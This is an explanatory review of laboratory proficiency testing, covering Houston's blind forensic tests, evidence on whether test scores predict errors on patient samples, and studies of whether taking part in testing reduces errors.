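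By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 cases. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's conclusion without seeing it. The other 861 cases were disguised. The table shows how many of those the analysts detected, and the cost in 2018 of supplies and of the open tests the laboratory bought.

| Type of work | Disguised cases completed | Detected | Supplies for disguised cases | Purchased open tests |
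|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol and drugs | 381 | 13 | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | $165 | $3,060 |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 | $20 | $6,060 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | $0 | $2,245 |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | $0 | $8,262 |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | $599 | $6,615 |

Analysts detected about 6% of the disguised test cases overall and 11% of those involving seized drugs. Some noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. Two analysts who sat near each other found that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. One examiner correctly suspected a test because the gun "smelled familiar". She had never examined that gun before.

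The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a disguised test and charges them a dollar for mistaking a real case for a test. The rewards help the division improve its disguises, but they also encourage analysts to look for tests, which may make them treat suspicious cases differently. Analysts may also have had suspicions that they never reported.

Hundl and colleagues rated all 901 cases satisfactory. They blamed the few unexpected results on the preparation of the samples. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it. But two other cases revealed mistakes by the laboratory. In the first, an analyst captured only some of the text messages on a phone. In the second, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work and went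 ahead with the drug analysis, which made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory changed its procedures after both. An ordinary open test would probably not have revealed the second mistake, because a purchased drug sample would not arrive with a police form requesting fingerprint work.

The perfect record therefore depends partly on what counts as satisfactory. If no fingerprints appeared on an object, for example, the case still passed as long as the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques. The record is also much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. With no errors in the 368 undetected blood cases, the true error rate is probably below about 0.8%. With none in 16 DNA and body-fluid cases, it could be as high as 17%. (Both figures are upper 95% confidence limits.)

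The results in *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) show how much the error rate can depend on whether inconclusive answers count as errors. In 51 cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners never matched bullets or cartridge cases fired by different guns, and never ruled out a match between two fired by the same gun. But in 225 of the 529 comparisons with a known answer of "same" or "different" (43%), they reported that they could not tell. (The paper gives 40.3% because it also counts 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) When the guns were different, examiners said so in only 37 of 143 comparisons.

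Neuman and colleagues do not count an inconclusive answer as an error, since a damaged bullet may not carry enough information for any examiner to decide. That is reasonable for a single bullet, but a laboratory that always answered "inconclusive" would make no errors by this definition. An inconclusive answer is much better than a false match for a suspect whose gun was not used, but it does not help clear them. The laboratory deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 43% is not an estimate for ordinary casework.

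Houston's results also cannot show whether its analysts do better on open tests, because the open and disguised samples were different. A laboratory willing to test itself this way and publish the results may also be better run than most.

### Why blind testing stayed rare

Supplies for disguised cases need not be expensive. In 2018 Houston spent about $30,000 on them, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and $28,000 on open tests. Labour costs far more. Five members of the quality division worked on the programme alongside their other duties, and Hundl and colleagues estimated that it needed at least two full-time staff. They did not put a price on this time, reasoning that accreditation already requires the laboratory to check its staff's competence.

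An outside organiser has a harder task than Houston's quality division because it needs help from a laboratory's customers. EPA advertised in a trade journal and contacted inspectors directly, but many of these inspectors were small firms that sent few samples and had little time. EPA ended up paying for the analyses and giving some customers containers and wipes. It had hoped that two customers would send samples to each laboratory, so that one customer's mistakes would not determine the laboratory's score, but most laboratories received samples from only one.

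Disguised samples can also contaminate real records. When the CDC planned a study of HIV testing in the 1990s, it rejected them partly because they might distort the national count of infections, and divided real patients' samples instead, according to Hearn (1995), in *Methodologies and Strategies in Laboratory Practice Research*. Houston keeps a list of the DNA profiles it uses in disguised cases so that they stay out of the national criminal database, but it has still accidentally uploaded two of them, according to minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025).

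Another obstacle is that blind testing requires many samples when errors are rare. Hearn reported that the CDC needed 8,000 samples to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point in HIV testing, where it expected an error rate of about 0.5%. Detecting a gap as large as the one for blood lead would take only about 115 results of each kind, by the usual formula for independent results. Blind testing is therefore most practical where laboratories perform badly, and very expensive for confirming that a laboratory performs well.

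Supporters reply that a programme can be useful without measuring an error rate precisely. Parsons and colleagues suggested that occasional disguised samples might deter laboratories from treating open ones specially. A few might be enough for this, since staff would not know which patients were invented. Hundl and colleagues also cite a finding that blind testing can cut errors by up to 46%. The figure comes from an experiment that Cowan and Koppl published in an economics journal in 2011, not from a trial in working laboratories.

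*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article about the Houston programme, argues that other large crime laboratories could adopt blind testing without substantially increasing their budgets, and that accreditors might eventually require it. It acknowledges that smaller laboratories without a quality division would struggle. They would also need case managers to handle communication between the police and the analysts, because an analyst who regularly speaks to investigating officers will soon notice one who knows nothing about the case. Hundl and colleagues propose that laboratories share samples and procedures, which would spread some of the cost.

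Houston's own programme has continued on a smaller scale. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers give a target of 29 test cases a month for 2025, down from 71 in 2018, with most of the reduction in seized drugs. The 2018 targets were 5% of each section's caseload, so the target may have fallen because the laboratory had fewer cases. The papers compare the number of test cases with the target but do not report how often analysts recognised a test or got one wrong.

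## Do proficiency-testing scores predict errors on patient samples?

Proficiency testing (PT) scores predict errors on patient samples fairly well for some automated chemistry tests. They predict errors much less well for work that depends on judgement, such as identifying fungi or finding tuberculosis bacteria under a microscope. A failure is also more informative than a pass, because laboratories that fail repeatedly usually have a problem, but a laboratory that gets a fifth of its results wrong will still pass in most years.

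### Fungi and cholesterol in New York

From 1982 to 1994, New York State sent fungi to 188 laboratories as an open test. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly et al., 1999) compared the answers with 88 of these laboratories' routine identifications of the same species from patients. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, the yeast that laboratories see most often, but for *Candida tropicalis*, *Candida glabrata* and other common disease-causing fungi, they were significantly higher on patients' samples than on the test. Such mistakes can affect treatment, since *C. glabrata* is more likely than *C. albicans* to resist the usual drug.

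Reilly and colleagues thought that staff took extra precautions with the test samples because wrong answers brought penalties. They also pointed out that the test fungi were ideal examples of their species, grown in the best conditions, whereas a fungus from a patient may grow slowly or look atypical. The programme's report on a later round, Wadsworth Center's *Critique January 2011* (2011), describes choosing the strain that best shows the typical features of its species. The pattern across species fits both explanations, because neither extra care nor a perfect culture can do much to help staff identify a yeast they already recognise easily.

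The open results were consistent enough for the researchers to accurately predict error rates in open testing. PT results can therefore be a reliable guide to how laboratories will do on PT samples but a poor guide to how they will do on patient samples.

Chemistry tests in the same state gave a more encouraging result. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) describes how state inspectors collected portions of two patients' samples from each of more than 200 laboratories. The laboratories had already tested these samples for cholesterol or for theophylline, an asthma drug whose effective dose is close to a toxic one. The state's laboratory then retested the samples by reference methods. Staff at the original laboratories could not have taken extra care with them, because they had reported their results before anyone asked for the samples.

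For theophylline, every laboratory that did badly in PT was also substandard on patients' samples, and 94% of those that did well in PT were sound. The 94% is impressive only if substandard laboratories were fairly common. If 7% of laboratories were substandard, someone who ignored PT and called every laboratory sound would be right 93% of the time. Two samples are also too few to judge a laboratory's routine work with much confidence.

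For cholesterol, patients' results were on average 1.5% too high, about the same bias as in PT. About 12% of them differed from the reference value by more than 10%, compared with roughly 15% of PT results. Laboratories therefore did slightly better on patients' samples than on test samples, the opposite of what Parsons and colleagues found for blood lead. Even so, errors put about 7% of patients' results in the wrong heart-risk category.

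The findings for cholesterol and fungi may differ because PT covers only the analysis. Rej points out that PT should predict routine accuracy well only if most errors arise at that stage. That is plausible for cholesterol, which an analyser measures in much the same way whoever loads the sample. To identify a fungus from a patient, staff must first grow it from the specimen and separate it from anything else in it. They skip these steps when PT supplies a ready-made culture.

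New York also tested how much laboratories gain from knowing when a test will arrive. It mailed blood-gas samples on a schedule, which gave staff time to recalibrate or replace the electrodes, and had inspectors deliver other samples on unannounced visits. The average score was 91.6% on the mailed samples and 87.6% on the unannounced ones. Scores on one type explained about half of the variation in scores on the other, so laboratories that did well on mailed samples tended to do well on unannounced ones too.

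### PT and daily quality control

Laboratories also check their instruments by regularly measuring control material, a practice called quality control. A lasting bias should appear in both quality control and PT. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) could compare the two for laboratories in its voluntary quality-control service. Lawson and colleagues report the correlations for four tests. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in PT bias that quality-control bias explains.

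| Test | Laboratories | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 151 | 0.79 | 62% |
| Phosphorus | 72 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Potassium | 61 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Aspartate aminotransferase (AST) | 80 | 0.49 | 24% |

For glucose, the best-fitting line is PT bias = 0.75 × quality-control bias − 0.83. A laboratory whose controls read 4% high would on average read about 2.2% high in PT. Chance errors in both measurements weaken a correlation, so the true relationship is probably stronger than it appears in the table. Even so, PT would be a poor way to identify the laboratories with the most biased AST results.

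PT indicated a laboratory's imprecision less well than its bias. When Lawson and colleagues ranked laboratories by their imprecision in PT and in quality control, the rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.48 for three of the tests and not significant for phosphorus. This is unsurprising, since a programme that sends a handful of samples a few times a year shows little about how much a laboratory's results vary from day to day.

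These correlations are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of patients' results. Control material is processed, like most PT material, and staff know what it is. An instrument that misreads processed serum could therefore look biased in both checks and still measure patients' blood correctly. CAP's comparison of PT with its calibration survey has the same weakness, but it suggests that calibration problems cause some PT failures. Across 33 substances, laboratories with unacceptable PT results were more likely to have these problems, and a badly calibrated instrument will usually give patients wrong results too.

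CAP's later figures confirm that poor performers tend to stay poor. Each year from 1992 to 1994, CAP put roughly the worst fifth of laboratories in chemistry into a "low" group. Of the 5,017 laboratories, 5.1% were in that group all three years, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. The figures were similar for blood-cell tests (4.8%, against 1.1% expected) and bacteriology (4.7%, against 0.9%).

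Lawson and colleagues took this as a sign that PT reflects lasting features of a laboratory and not just luck. That seems right, but luck could still matter a lot. If a fifth of laboratories were in the low group each year, only about a quarter of those stayed there throughout. The lasting features may also have nothing to do with how laboratories test patient samples. A laboratory will score poorly every year if it is always careless with PT forms, and well if it always gives PT samples to its best analyst.

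### Two ways of checking tuberculosis laboratories

Many laboratories diagnose tuberculosis by looking for the bacteria in a stained sputum smear under a microscope. An organiser can check them with a panel test, in which it sends slides whose contents it knows, or by blinded rechecking, in which a second person rereads routine slides without seeing the original result. Ayana, Kidanemariam and colleagues used both methods at eight laboratories in eastern Ethiopia in *External quality assessment for acid fast bacilli smear microscopy* (2015).

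A recheck of 578 routine slides found 32 errors (5.5%). Twenty were missed infections, and twelve were reports of bacteria that were not there. For the panel test, each laboratory received ten slides to stain, read and grade. Five were negative, two were "scanty" (one to nine bacteria in 100 microscope fields), and three ranged from 1+ to 3+.

| Laboratory | Routine positives read correctly | Routine negatives read correctly | Panel slides graded wrongly, out of 10 |
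|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 6 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 7 | 91% | 100% | 4 |
| 8 | 67% | 83% | 5 |

The two checks ranked the laboratories differently. Laboratory 5 had the worst panel result but a perfect record on routine slides. Laboratory 8 was average on the panel, but two-thirds of the routine slides it had called positive were negative, so it may have been sending people without tuberculosis for months of treatment. The rank correlation between the panel results and overall agreement on routine slides was 0.08, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With only eight laboratories, however, a fairly strong relationship could easily produce a correlation that low by chance.

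Part of the mismatch arises because the panel counts include slides on which the laboratory found the bacteria but gave the wrong grade, which would not change the diagnosis. Counting only wrong diagnoses does not rescue the panel test, though. Laboratory 8 misread one of its five negative panel slides, while four laboratories that never made this mistake in the rechecked routine work misread two. Across all eight laboratories, 17 of the 80 panel slides got the wrong diagnosis, or 21%. (The paper prints 25.25%.)

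In a larger study in another part of the country, the two checks also found major errors mostly in different types of clinic. *The Quality of Sputum Smear Microscopy* (Manalebh, Demissie and colleagues, 2015) covered 37 private laboratories: 4 in hospitals, 11 in "higher" clinics with specialist doctors and 22 in "medium" clinics. A major error meant missing a clearly positive slide or calling a negative one clearly positive. On routine slides, the higher clinics made five of the six major errors, although they supplied only 255 of the 1,123 slides. Medium clinics made all four major errors on the panel.

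The panel result is weak evidence that medium clinics were worse. They read two-thirds of the clinics' panel slides, so even if every error were independent, they would make all four errors by chance about one time in five. The evidence is weaker still because one clinic made three of the four. The routine result is harder to attribute to chance, since by the same reasoning the higher clinics would make at least five of the clinics' six errors only about once in 200 such studies.

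In both studies, laboratories did worse on the panel than on routine slides, probably because organisers include a higher share of difficult slides than laboratories see in routine work. In the private laboratories, 8 of the 13 wrong diagnoses on the panel were scanty slides read as negative. Only one member of staff at each of the 37 laboratories read the panel, but the laboratories employed 78 in total, so staff who weren't tested may have made the mistakes on routine slides.

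Rechecking reflects the service patients receive more closely than panel testing does, but it also misses some errors. If a slide is badly stained, the second reader may miss the bacteria just as the first did, whereas an unstained panel slide also tests the laboratory's staining. Ayana and colleagues also suspected that some laboratories had kept their better slides for rechecking, despite instructions to keep them all. An organiser who uses only one method will miss some poorly performing laboratories that the other would find.

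### Routine bacteria in Korea

A Korean programme uses both kinds of check for antibiotic resistance. *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 13 university hospitals, some of which test bacteria from patients to see which drugs still work. Every quarter, a quality control centre sends out about five strains with known properties. It also retests a random 5% or so of each testing laboratory's routine bacteria and compares the results.

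No laboratory failed on the strains with known properties in 226 reports between 2020 and 2024. The pass rate on retested routine bacteria was also 100% from 2020 to 2022, but it fell to 96.2% in 2023 and 2024. Because every laboratory passed on the known strains, those results could not have predicted which laboratories would fail on the routine bacteria.

The detailed scores show a similar gap for pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. The laboratory that tested it scored 98% to 100% on known strains from 2020 to 2022, but its routine pneumococcus results agreed with the quality control centre's only 89.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the first score also covers other bacteria and easier tasks, such as naming the species, and the second comes from only 21 samples.

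A disagreement on a routine sample is not always a mistake either. Staff often test a drug by placing a disc of it among growing bacteria and measuring the clear zone where the bacteria die. For one new drug, bacteria are classed as resistant if the zone is 20 millimetres or less and susceptible if it is 21 or more. The two laboratories disagreed on 3 of 870 samples. In each case the first laboratory measured 19 or 20 millimetres and the quality control centre measured between 22 and 26. Such bacteria are near the dividing line, and either measurement could be wrong. A proficiency-testing organiser can avoid this problem by choosing strains that are not near the line, but patient samples can include strains that are.

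Retesting also revealed faults that test strains might have missed. Over the five years, there were 30 serious disagreements, in which one laboratory found the bacteria resistant and the other found them susceptible. Five came from data entry, including a spreadsheet with faulty logic, and nine came from misreading results. All nine misreadings occurred before the centre gave staff extra training, but Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training caused the improvement.

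### When the test material causes the error

For blood tests, the material used in PT can weaken the link between PT scores and patients' results. New York sent its laboratories liquid human serum and a freeze-dried product in the same PT round. Rej reports that the coefficient of variation between laboratories for glucose was 6.9% on both. For creatinine, which doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work, it was 10.4% on the liquid serum and 44.9% on the freeze-dried product. Anyone who saw only the freeze-dried result would have concluded that the state's creatinine testing was very unreliable.

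The freeze-dried material was probably not commutable for creatinine, so some methods measured its creatinine inaccurately. It is less likely that laboratories added the wrong amount of water to the powder, because that would have affected the glucose results too.

*Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* separates genuine bias in the tests from distortion caused by the proficiency-testing (PT) material. Researchers in China measured 29 frozen serum samples and two commercial PT materials with eight brands of test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which doctors use to detect an underactive or overactive thyroid. The brands' average biases ranged from 14% too low to 10% too high. The PT materials added distortions ranging from 42% too low to 12% too high, so the largest distortion was three times the largest genuine bias.

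A distortion of 42% would make an accurate laboratory look badly wrong if the organiser scored it against the true value. A smaller distortion can also cancel out a real error. If a brand reads everything 10% too high but the material lowers its results by 10%, the result is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 of the true value, so the laboratory seems almost perfect even though it overstates every patient's result by 10%.

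Even PT samples made from natural material can fail to reveal errors. Some patients' blood contains drugs or waste products that interfere with certain tests, and PT samples seldom contain them. Aspirin, for instance, can distort some older tests for paracetamol, so a laboratory using one of these tests could pass every PT round and still give a wrong result for a patient who had taken both drugs.

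Organisers sometimes have little choice but to score laboratories against their peer group, although this hides any error the whole group shares. *Longitudinal Evaluation of AFP and CEA External Proficiency Testing* concerns two substances that doctors measure to follow certain cancers. Neither has a reference method, so the organiser accepts any result within 24% of the average for the same manufacturer's tests. If one manufacturer's tests average 10 units on a sample and another's average 7, laboratories reporting their own manufacturer's average would all pass. But a patient who moved from a hospital using the first test to one using the second might seem to have a shrinking tumour.

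Peterson and colleagues recommended that PT samples resemble patient samples as closely as possible, and that organisers add small studies of frozen serum from a single patient. Fully checking every batch is impractical because a material may suit one brand of test but not another. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* found that only pooled patient serum seemed suitable for troponin, a protein used to detect heart damage. It proposed including at least one such pool in each round and using it to correct the other results.

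For example, if one brand of test reads the patients' pool 5% too high and the processed material 30% too high, the material's own effect is 1.30 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.24. The organiser divides that brand's results on similar material by 1.24, which leaves the 5% bias that affects patients. The correction assumes that the material distorts every concentration by the same percentage, which may not be true.

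Recent work on hormones takes a similar approach. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* included a few unprocessed samples in a regular survey to separate distortion caused by the survey material from the tests' own biases for testosterone, progesterone and oestradiol. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* extends the idea to general chemistry, adding unprocessed serum only occasionally to keep the cost down. These occasional samples can show whether a brand's scores over the years reflect its accuracy on patient samples, but not whether an individual laboratory is accurate.

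### How often the pass rule catches a poor laboratory

Even with perfect material and no special treatment, 15 samples a year would identify only very bad laboratories. Under the American rule for routine chemistry, a laboratory passes a round if at least four of its five results are acceptable. A laboratory that gets 20% of its results wrong would therefore pass about 74% of rounds, assuming its errors are independent.

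- The chance that all five results are right is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%.
- The chance that exactly one is wrong is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41.0%.
- The laboratory therefore passes 73.7% of rounds and fails 26.3%.

Legal consequences begin only if it fails at least two rounds out of three.

- The chance of failing exactly two is 3 × 0.263² × 0.737, or 15.3%.
- The chance of failing all three is 0.263³, or 1.8%.
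- The total is about 17%.

The same steps give the figures for other error rates.

| Results wrong | Fails one round | Fails at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 26% | 17% |
| 30% | 47% | 46% |
| 50% | 81% | 91% |

Suppose that 100 laboratories get 20% of their results wrong and 900 get 5% wrong. In a year, the rule will catch about 17 of the poor laboratories and one of the better ones. Nearly every laboratory it catches is a poor one, but it misses about 83 of the 100 poor laboratories. This is consistent with New York's theophylline results, where laboratories with a bad PT record always had bad results for patients too. If each year is independent, a laboratory that keeps getting 20% of its results wrong has about a 61% chance of being caught within five years.

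Real errors are seldom independent. A faulty batch of reagent may spoil all five results in one round and none in the next. If a laboratory gets every result wrong in a fifth of its rounds and none wrong in the rest, its chance of failing two out of three rounds falls from 17% to 10%. A laboratory that always misreads the one very low sample in each set, and gets the other four right, is also wrong 20% of the time but never fails.

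Even a laboratory that gets all 15 samples right in a year could have a true error rate as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Peterson and colleagues recommended evaluating other numbers of samples and rounds. Doubling the samples to ten per round, with the same 80% pass mark, would raise the chance of catching a laboratory that gets 30% wrong from 46% to 67%. For one that gets 20% wrong, the chance would rise only from 17% to 24%, because its average score is exactly the pass mark. To catch more of these laboratories, regulators would have to raise the pass mark or narrow the acceptance limits, which would also fail more good laboratories.

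### Bullets in court

Firearms examiners cite their PT records in criminal trials as evidence of their expertise, but *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) argues that most such records cannot support claims about accuracy. Error rates on the main commercial firearms tests are generally 1% or less, but the tests are usually easy for a competent examiner, and the president of the company that sells them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. The company also says that its tests do not establish error rates for the profession.

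One of its 2023 tests had a very different result. Examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet, and none did. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and 275 of 279 examiners correctly excluded it. In 840 comparisons of the other three, the 280 examiners made 161 false matches (19%) and 272 correct exclusions (32%), and called 407 inconclusive (48%).

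The error rate depends heavily on how one scores inconclusive answers. The company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer, which gives an error rate of 19%. If inconclusive answers count as errors, since the bullets did come from different guns, the rate is 68%. If one leaves them out, it is 37%, though Scurich and Albright put it at up to 35%. Houston's disguised firearms cases raise the same scoring problem.

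None of these figures is a sound estimate of how often examiners make false matches in real cases. The bullets varied from one test set to another, even though the same guns had fired them. The examiners' professional association appointed a committee to investigate the results, and one member who bought two sets found marks clear enough for a definite answer in only one. Some examiners also assumed that at least one bullet had to match. The committee ruled out swapped samples and blamed the examiners' decisions. Scurich and Albright put more of the blame on the test's design and the profession's methods.

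Defenders of PT can reply that a test may be useful without measuring an error rate. Scurich and Albright accept this, and compare PT to checking an instrument's calibration. Failing the check undermines any claim that the instrument is accurate, even though passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field. Even the easy bullet was useful in this way, because the four examiners who could not exclude it probably need retraining. Similar confusion occurred in a real case in Rhode Island in 2024, when three crime laboratory examiners declared a match between items that could not have come from the same type of gun.

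The reply gives laboratories and regulators a good reason to use PT to find people who should stop working until they improve. It does not justify an examiner telling a jury that a perfect PT record shows how rarely the examiner is wrong.

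## Does taking part in proficiency testing reduce errors?

Laboratories that take part in proficiency testing (PT) usually get better at it, but nobody has clearly shown that they make fewer errors on patients' samples as a result. Peterson and colleagues reached this conclusion in their 2008 review for the CDC. They found plenty of experience and anecdote supporting PT, but no study that "unequivocally demonstrates" fewer errors in routine work. The working group behind the review included executives of organisations that sell PT, who had a strong incentive to cite such a study if they knew of one.

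The main studies published since then have not changed that conclusion. The most relevant ones, from Norway, measured PT scores and patients' blood sugar, not errors on patients' samples. PT's effect is hard to measure partly because few laboratories remain outside it to serve as a comparison group. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 countries, of which 21, including the United States, Germany and France, require participation by law. Norway does not require it, but 99% of its general practitioners' offices belonged to the national scheme in 2018.

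### Experience or the passage of time?

Tholen and colleagues (1995) used data from 1987 to 1993 to calculate error rates by how many years laboratories had taken part in EXCEL, one of two PT programmes run by the College of American Pathologists (CAP). Lawson and colleagues reprint the results, and the table shows those for five of the seven kinds of test.

| Unacceptable results | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later years |
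|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemistry | 7.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| Blood-cell tests, numerical | 6.0% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Common immunology | 8.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Drug levels | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Blood banking | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

In routine chemistry, laboratories had 16 fewer unacceptable results per thousand after their fourth year than in their first. Peterson and colleagues thought that the rapid improvement in the first three or four years came from learning how to do proficiency testing, and that the slower improvement afterwards came from better testing. The figures only partly fit this account, because error rates after the fourth year fell in five of the seven kinds of test but rose slightly in routine chemistry and blood banking.

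The table also mixes experience with calendar time. A laboratory that joined in 1987 reached its fifth year in 1991, and it might have bought a better analyser by then. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare laboratories with different amounts of experience in the same year. Suppose laboratory A joined in 1987 and laboratory B in 1990. If experience reduces errors, A should make fewer errors than B in 1991. If they do equally well in 1991 and both improve by 1992, the cause is more likely to be something that affects all laboratories, such as better instruments.

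Tholen and colleagues separated the effects of calendar time and experience for four kinds of test over three periods, which gave 12 analyses. Calendar time had a significant effect in all 12 (p < 0.001 in each), but experience had a significant effect in only five. Much of the improvement in the table therefore probably came from changes that affected both new and experienced laboratories.

Experience may still help in the first few years. Four of the five significant results came from the shortest period, 1991 to 1993, which had the most laboratories and probably the largest share of newcomers, and none came from the longest, 1987 to 1993. A benefit confined to the first few years would produce this pattern, but so would a small lasting benefit that was detectable only in the larger samples. The shortest period included 1,379 chemistry laboratories and the longest only 247, which suggests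 that each analysis followed only laboratories that took part throughout the period. If so, the effect of time cannot be explained by weak laboratories dropping out.

### The first two years of federal testing

An older study also found improvement but could not attribute it to PT. Finkel and Rowen (1973), in *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics*, examined the first two years of the CDC's programme for laboratories that did business across state lines. Every three months, the CDC sent samples to 268 licensed laboratories, which could lose their licences for poor results, and to several hundred volunteers, which did not face this penalty. A laboratory's error was the percentage difference between its result and the target value, which was the average result from a group of reference laboratories. For example, if the target for cholesterol was 166.5 and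 a laboratory reported 185, its error was 11%.

Finkel and Rowen counted time from each laboratory's first test, so a laboratory that joined in 1970 was a beginner that year even though others had already completed several rounds. The average error did not change significantly for any of the 13 substances they followed, but the scatter of results fell for most of them. As in Finkel and Miller's survey, the scatter is more informative than the average.

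The volunteers improved more than the licensed laboratories. Their results were initially more scattered than the licensed laboratories' for 10 of the 13 substances, but after about two years they were less scattered for seven. The threat of losing a licence was therefore not necessary for improvement, although the volunteers also had more room to improve. The comparison cannot show whether PT itself was necessary, because both groups took the same tests.

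The number of laboratories at least tripled over the two years, so only those that joined early had results for an eighth or ninth round. Finkel and Rowen assumed that early and late joiners were equally good. If the early joiners were better, scatter would seem to fall with experience even if no laboratory had improved.

Other programmes of the period gave conflicting results. Scores in CAP's programme improved significantly over 20 years, but New York City's health department found no significant improvement between 1964 and 1968. Finkel and Rowen found such figures hard to interpret, partly because technology and scoring had changed and laboratories could take special care with samples they knew were tests.

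### Norwegian doctors' offices

Norway has much longer records for small laboratories. Its doctors' offices do many simple blood and urine tests themselves, and a national non-profit, Noklus, sends them PT samples. *Effect of Participating in a Quality Improvement System over Time* (Bukve, Stavelin and Sandberg, 2016) analysed 19 rounds between 2006 and 2015, averaging more than 2,000 participants each. The tests were for glucose, haemoglobin and C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of infection or inflammation. The share of participants with good results rose gradually for all three, and the share with poor results fell.

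Offices that had taken part more times were more likely to perform well, even after adjustment for other factors. Good performance was also associated with the type of instrument, weekly quality control, doing at least ten tests a week, and having staff with laboratory qualifications. Bukve and colleagues concluded that taking part improves the quality of testing. But calendar year is not among the factors they list, so the apparent effect of taking part repeatedly may include improvements that would have happened anyway.

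The Norwegian scores should reflect performance on patients' samples better than most PT scores do, because Noklus uses whole blood. It behaved like patients' blood on all the office instruments tested for CRP and haemoglobin, but on only some of those tested for glucose.

An earlier study of a urine test for early kidney damage, *Point-of-care urine albumin in general practice offices* (Bukve, Røraas and colleagues, 2015), also found gradual improvement. The number of participating offices grew from 473 in 1998 to 1,160 in 2012, so at least 59% of those in the last round had not been in the first. The improvement could therefore have come partly from better offices joining.

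Besides sending samples, Noklus runs courses, visits offices and evaluates instruments. If an office improves after a visit, its PT results may not have contributed, although they may have helped the visitor find the problems.

*Availability and analytical quality of hemoglobin A1c point-of-care testing* (Tollånes, Jenum and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to showing an effect on patients. It linked the PT records of Norwegian doctors' offices to the haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) levels of their patients with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, and doctors use it to decide whether to change diabetes treatment. Among the 21,900 patients whose offices did this test themselves, the median level was about 6.9%.

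Noklus offers four HbA1c rounds a year. Patients whose offices took part in only one or two had HbA1c levels 0.17 percentage points higher, on average, than patients whose offices took part in all four (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28). Levels were also 0.04 percentage points lower for each extra point on an office's accuracy score, which ran from 0 to 4. Offices with poor scores tended to report levels that were too low, so measurement error does not explain the second result. Their patients' true levels were probably even higher than recorded.

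For each extra point on the accuracy scale, the odds that a patient had received a recommended test for nerve damage in the feet were 18% higher, as were the odds of a referral to an eye doctor. A more accurate HbA1c result is unlikely to remind a doctor to test a patient's feet. A more plausible explanation for both results is that well-run offices maintain their instruments and also remember foot tests and eye referrals.

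Tollånes and colleagues found no link between how often offices took part in PT for haemoglobin, CRP or urine albumin and their patients' HbA1c. This is slight evidence against the explanation that frequent participation is only a sign of a well-run office, because offices that took part more often in these schemes should then also have had patients with lower HbA1c. But these schemes had only two rounds a year, which made a link harder to detect.

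### Six explanations for better scores

Peterson and colleagues listed six reasons why PT scores improve, which they took from the study of fungus identification in New York. They thought the last three supported the idea that PT improves work on patients' samples.

| Why scores improve | Would results for patients improve? | Would it happen without PT? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor laboratories stop doing the test, or correct long-standing problems | Yes, if they correct the problem or send samples to a better laboratory | Less often |
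| PT samples and report forms get better | No | Not applicable |
| Staff get used to the programme | No | Not applicable |
| Laboratories find and correct problems with their methods | Yes | Partly |
| Laboratories adopt more accurate methods | Yes | Partly |
| Staff are better trained and more skilled | Yes | Partly |

The last column is needed because an improvement for patients may have causes other than PT. A hospital may replace an old analyser that has broken down, or new staff may arrive with better training. Peterson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much each cause contributed.

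Attrition, the departure of poor laboratories, can greatly lower the average error rate. Suppose 90 laboratories get 4% of their results wrong and 10 get 20% wrong. The average error rate is (90 × 4 + 10 × 20) ÷ 100, or 5.6%. If the ten poor laboratories leave, the average falls to 4.0%, though none of the others has improved. This 29% fall is larger than the 22% fall in CAP's chemistry figures between the first year and the years after the fourth.

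Newcomers can have the opposite effect. Suppose the original 100 laboratories stay and reduce their average error rate from 5.6% to 4.6%, while ten new ones join with error rates of 20%. The overall average rises to (100 × 4.6 + 10 × 20) ÷ 110, or 6.0%, even though the original laboratories improved. To avoid both problems, Peterson and colleagues recommended following the same laboratories over several years.

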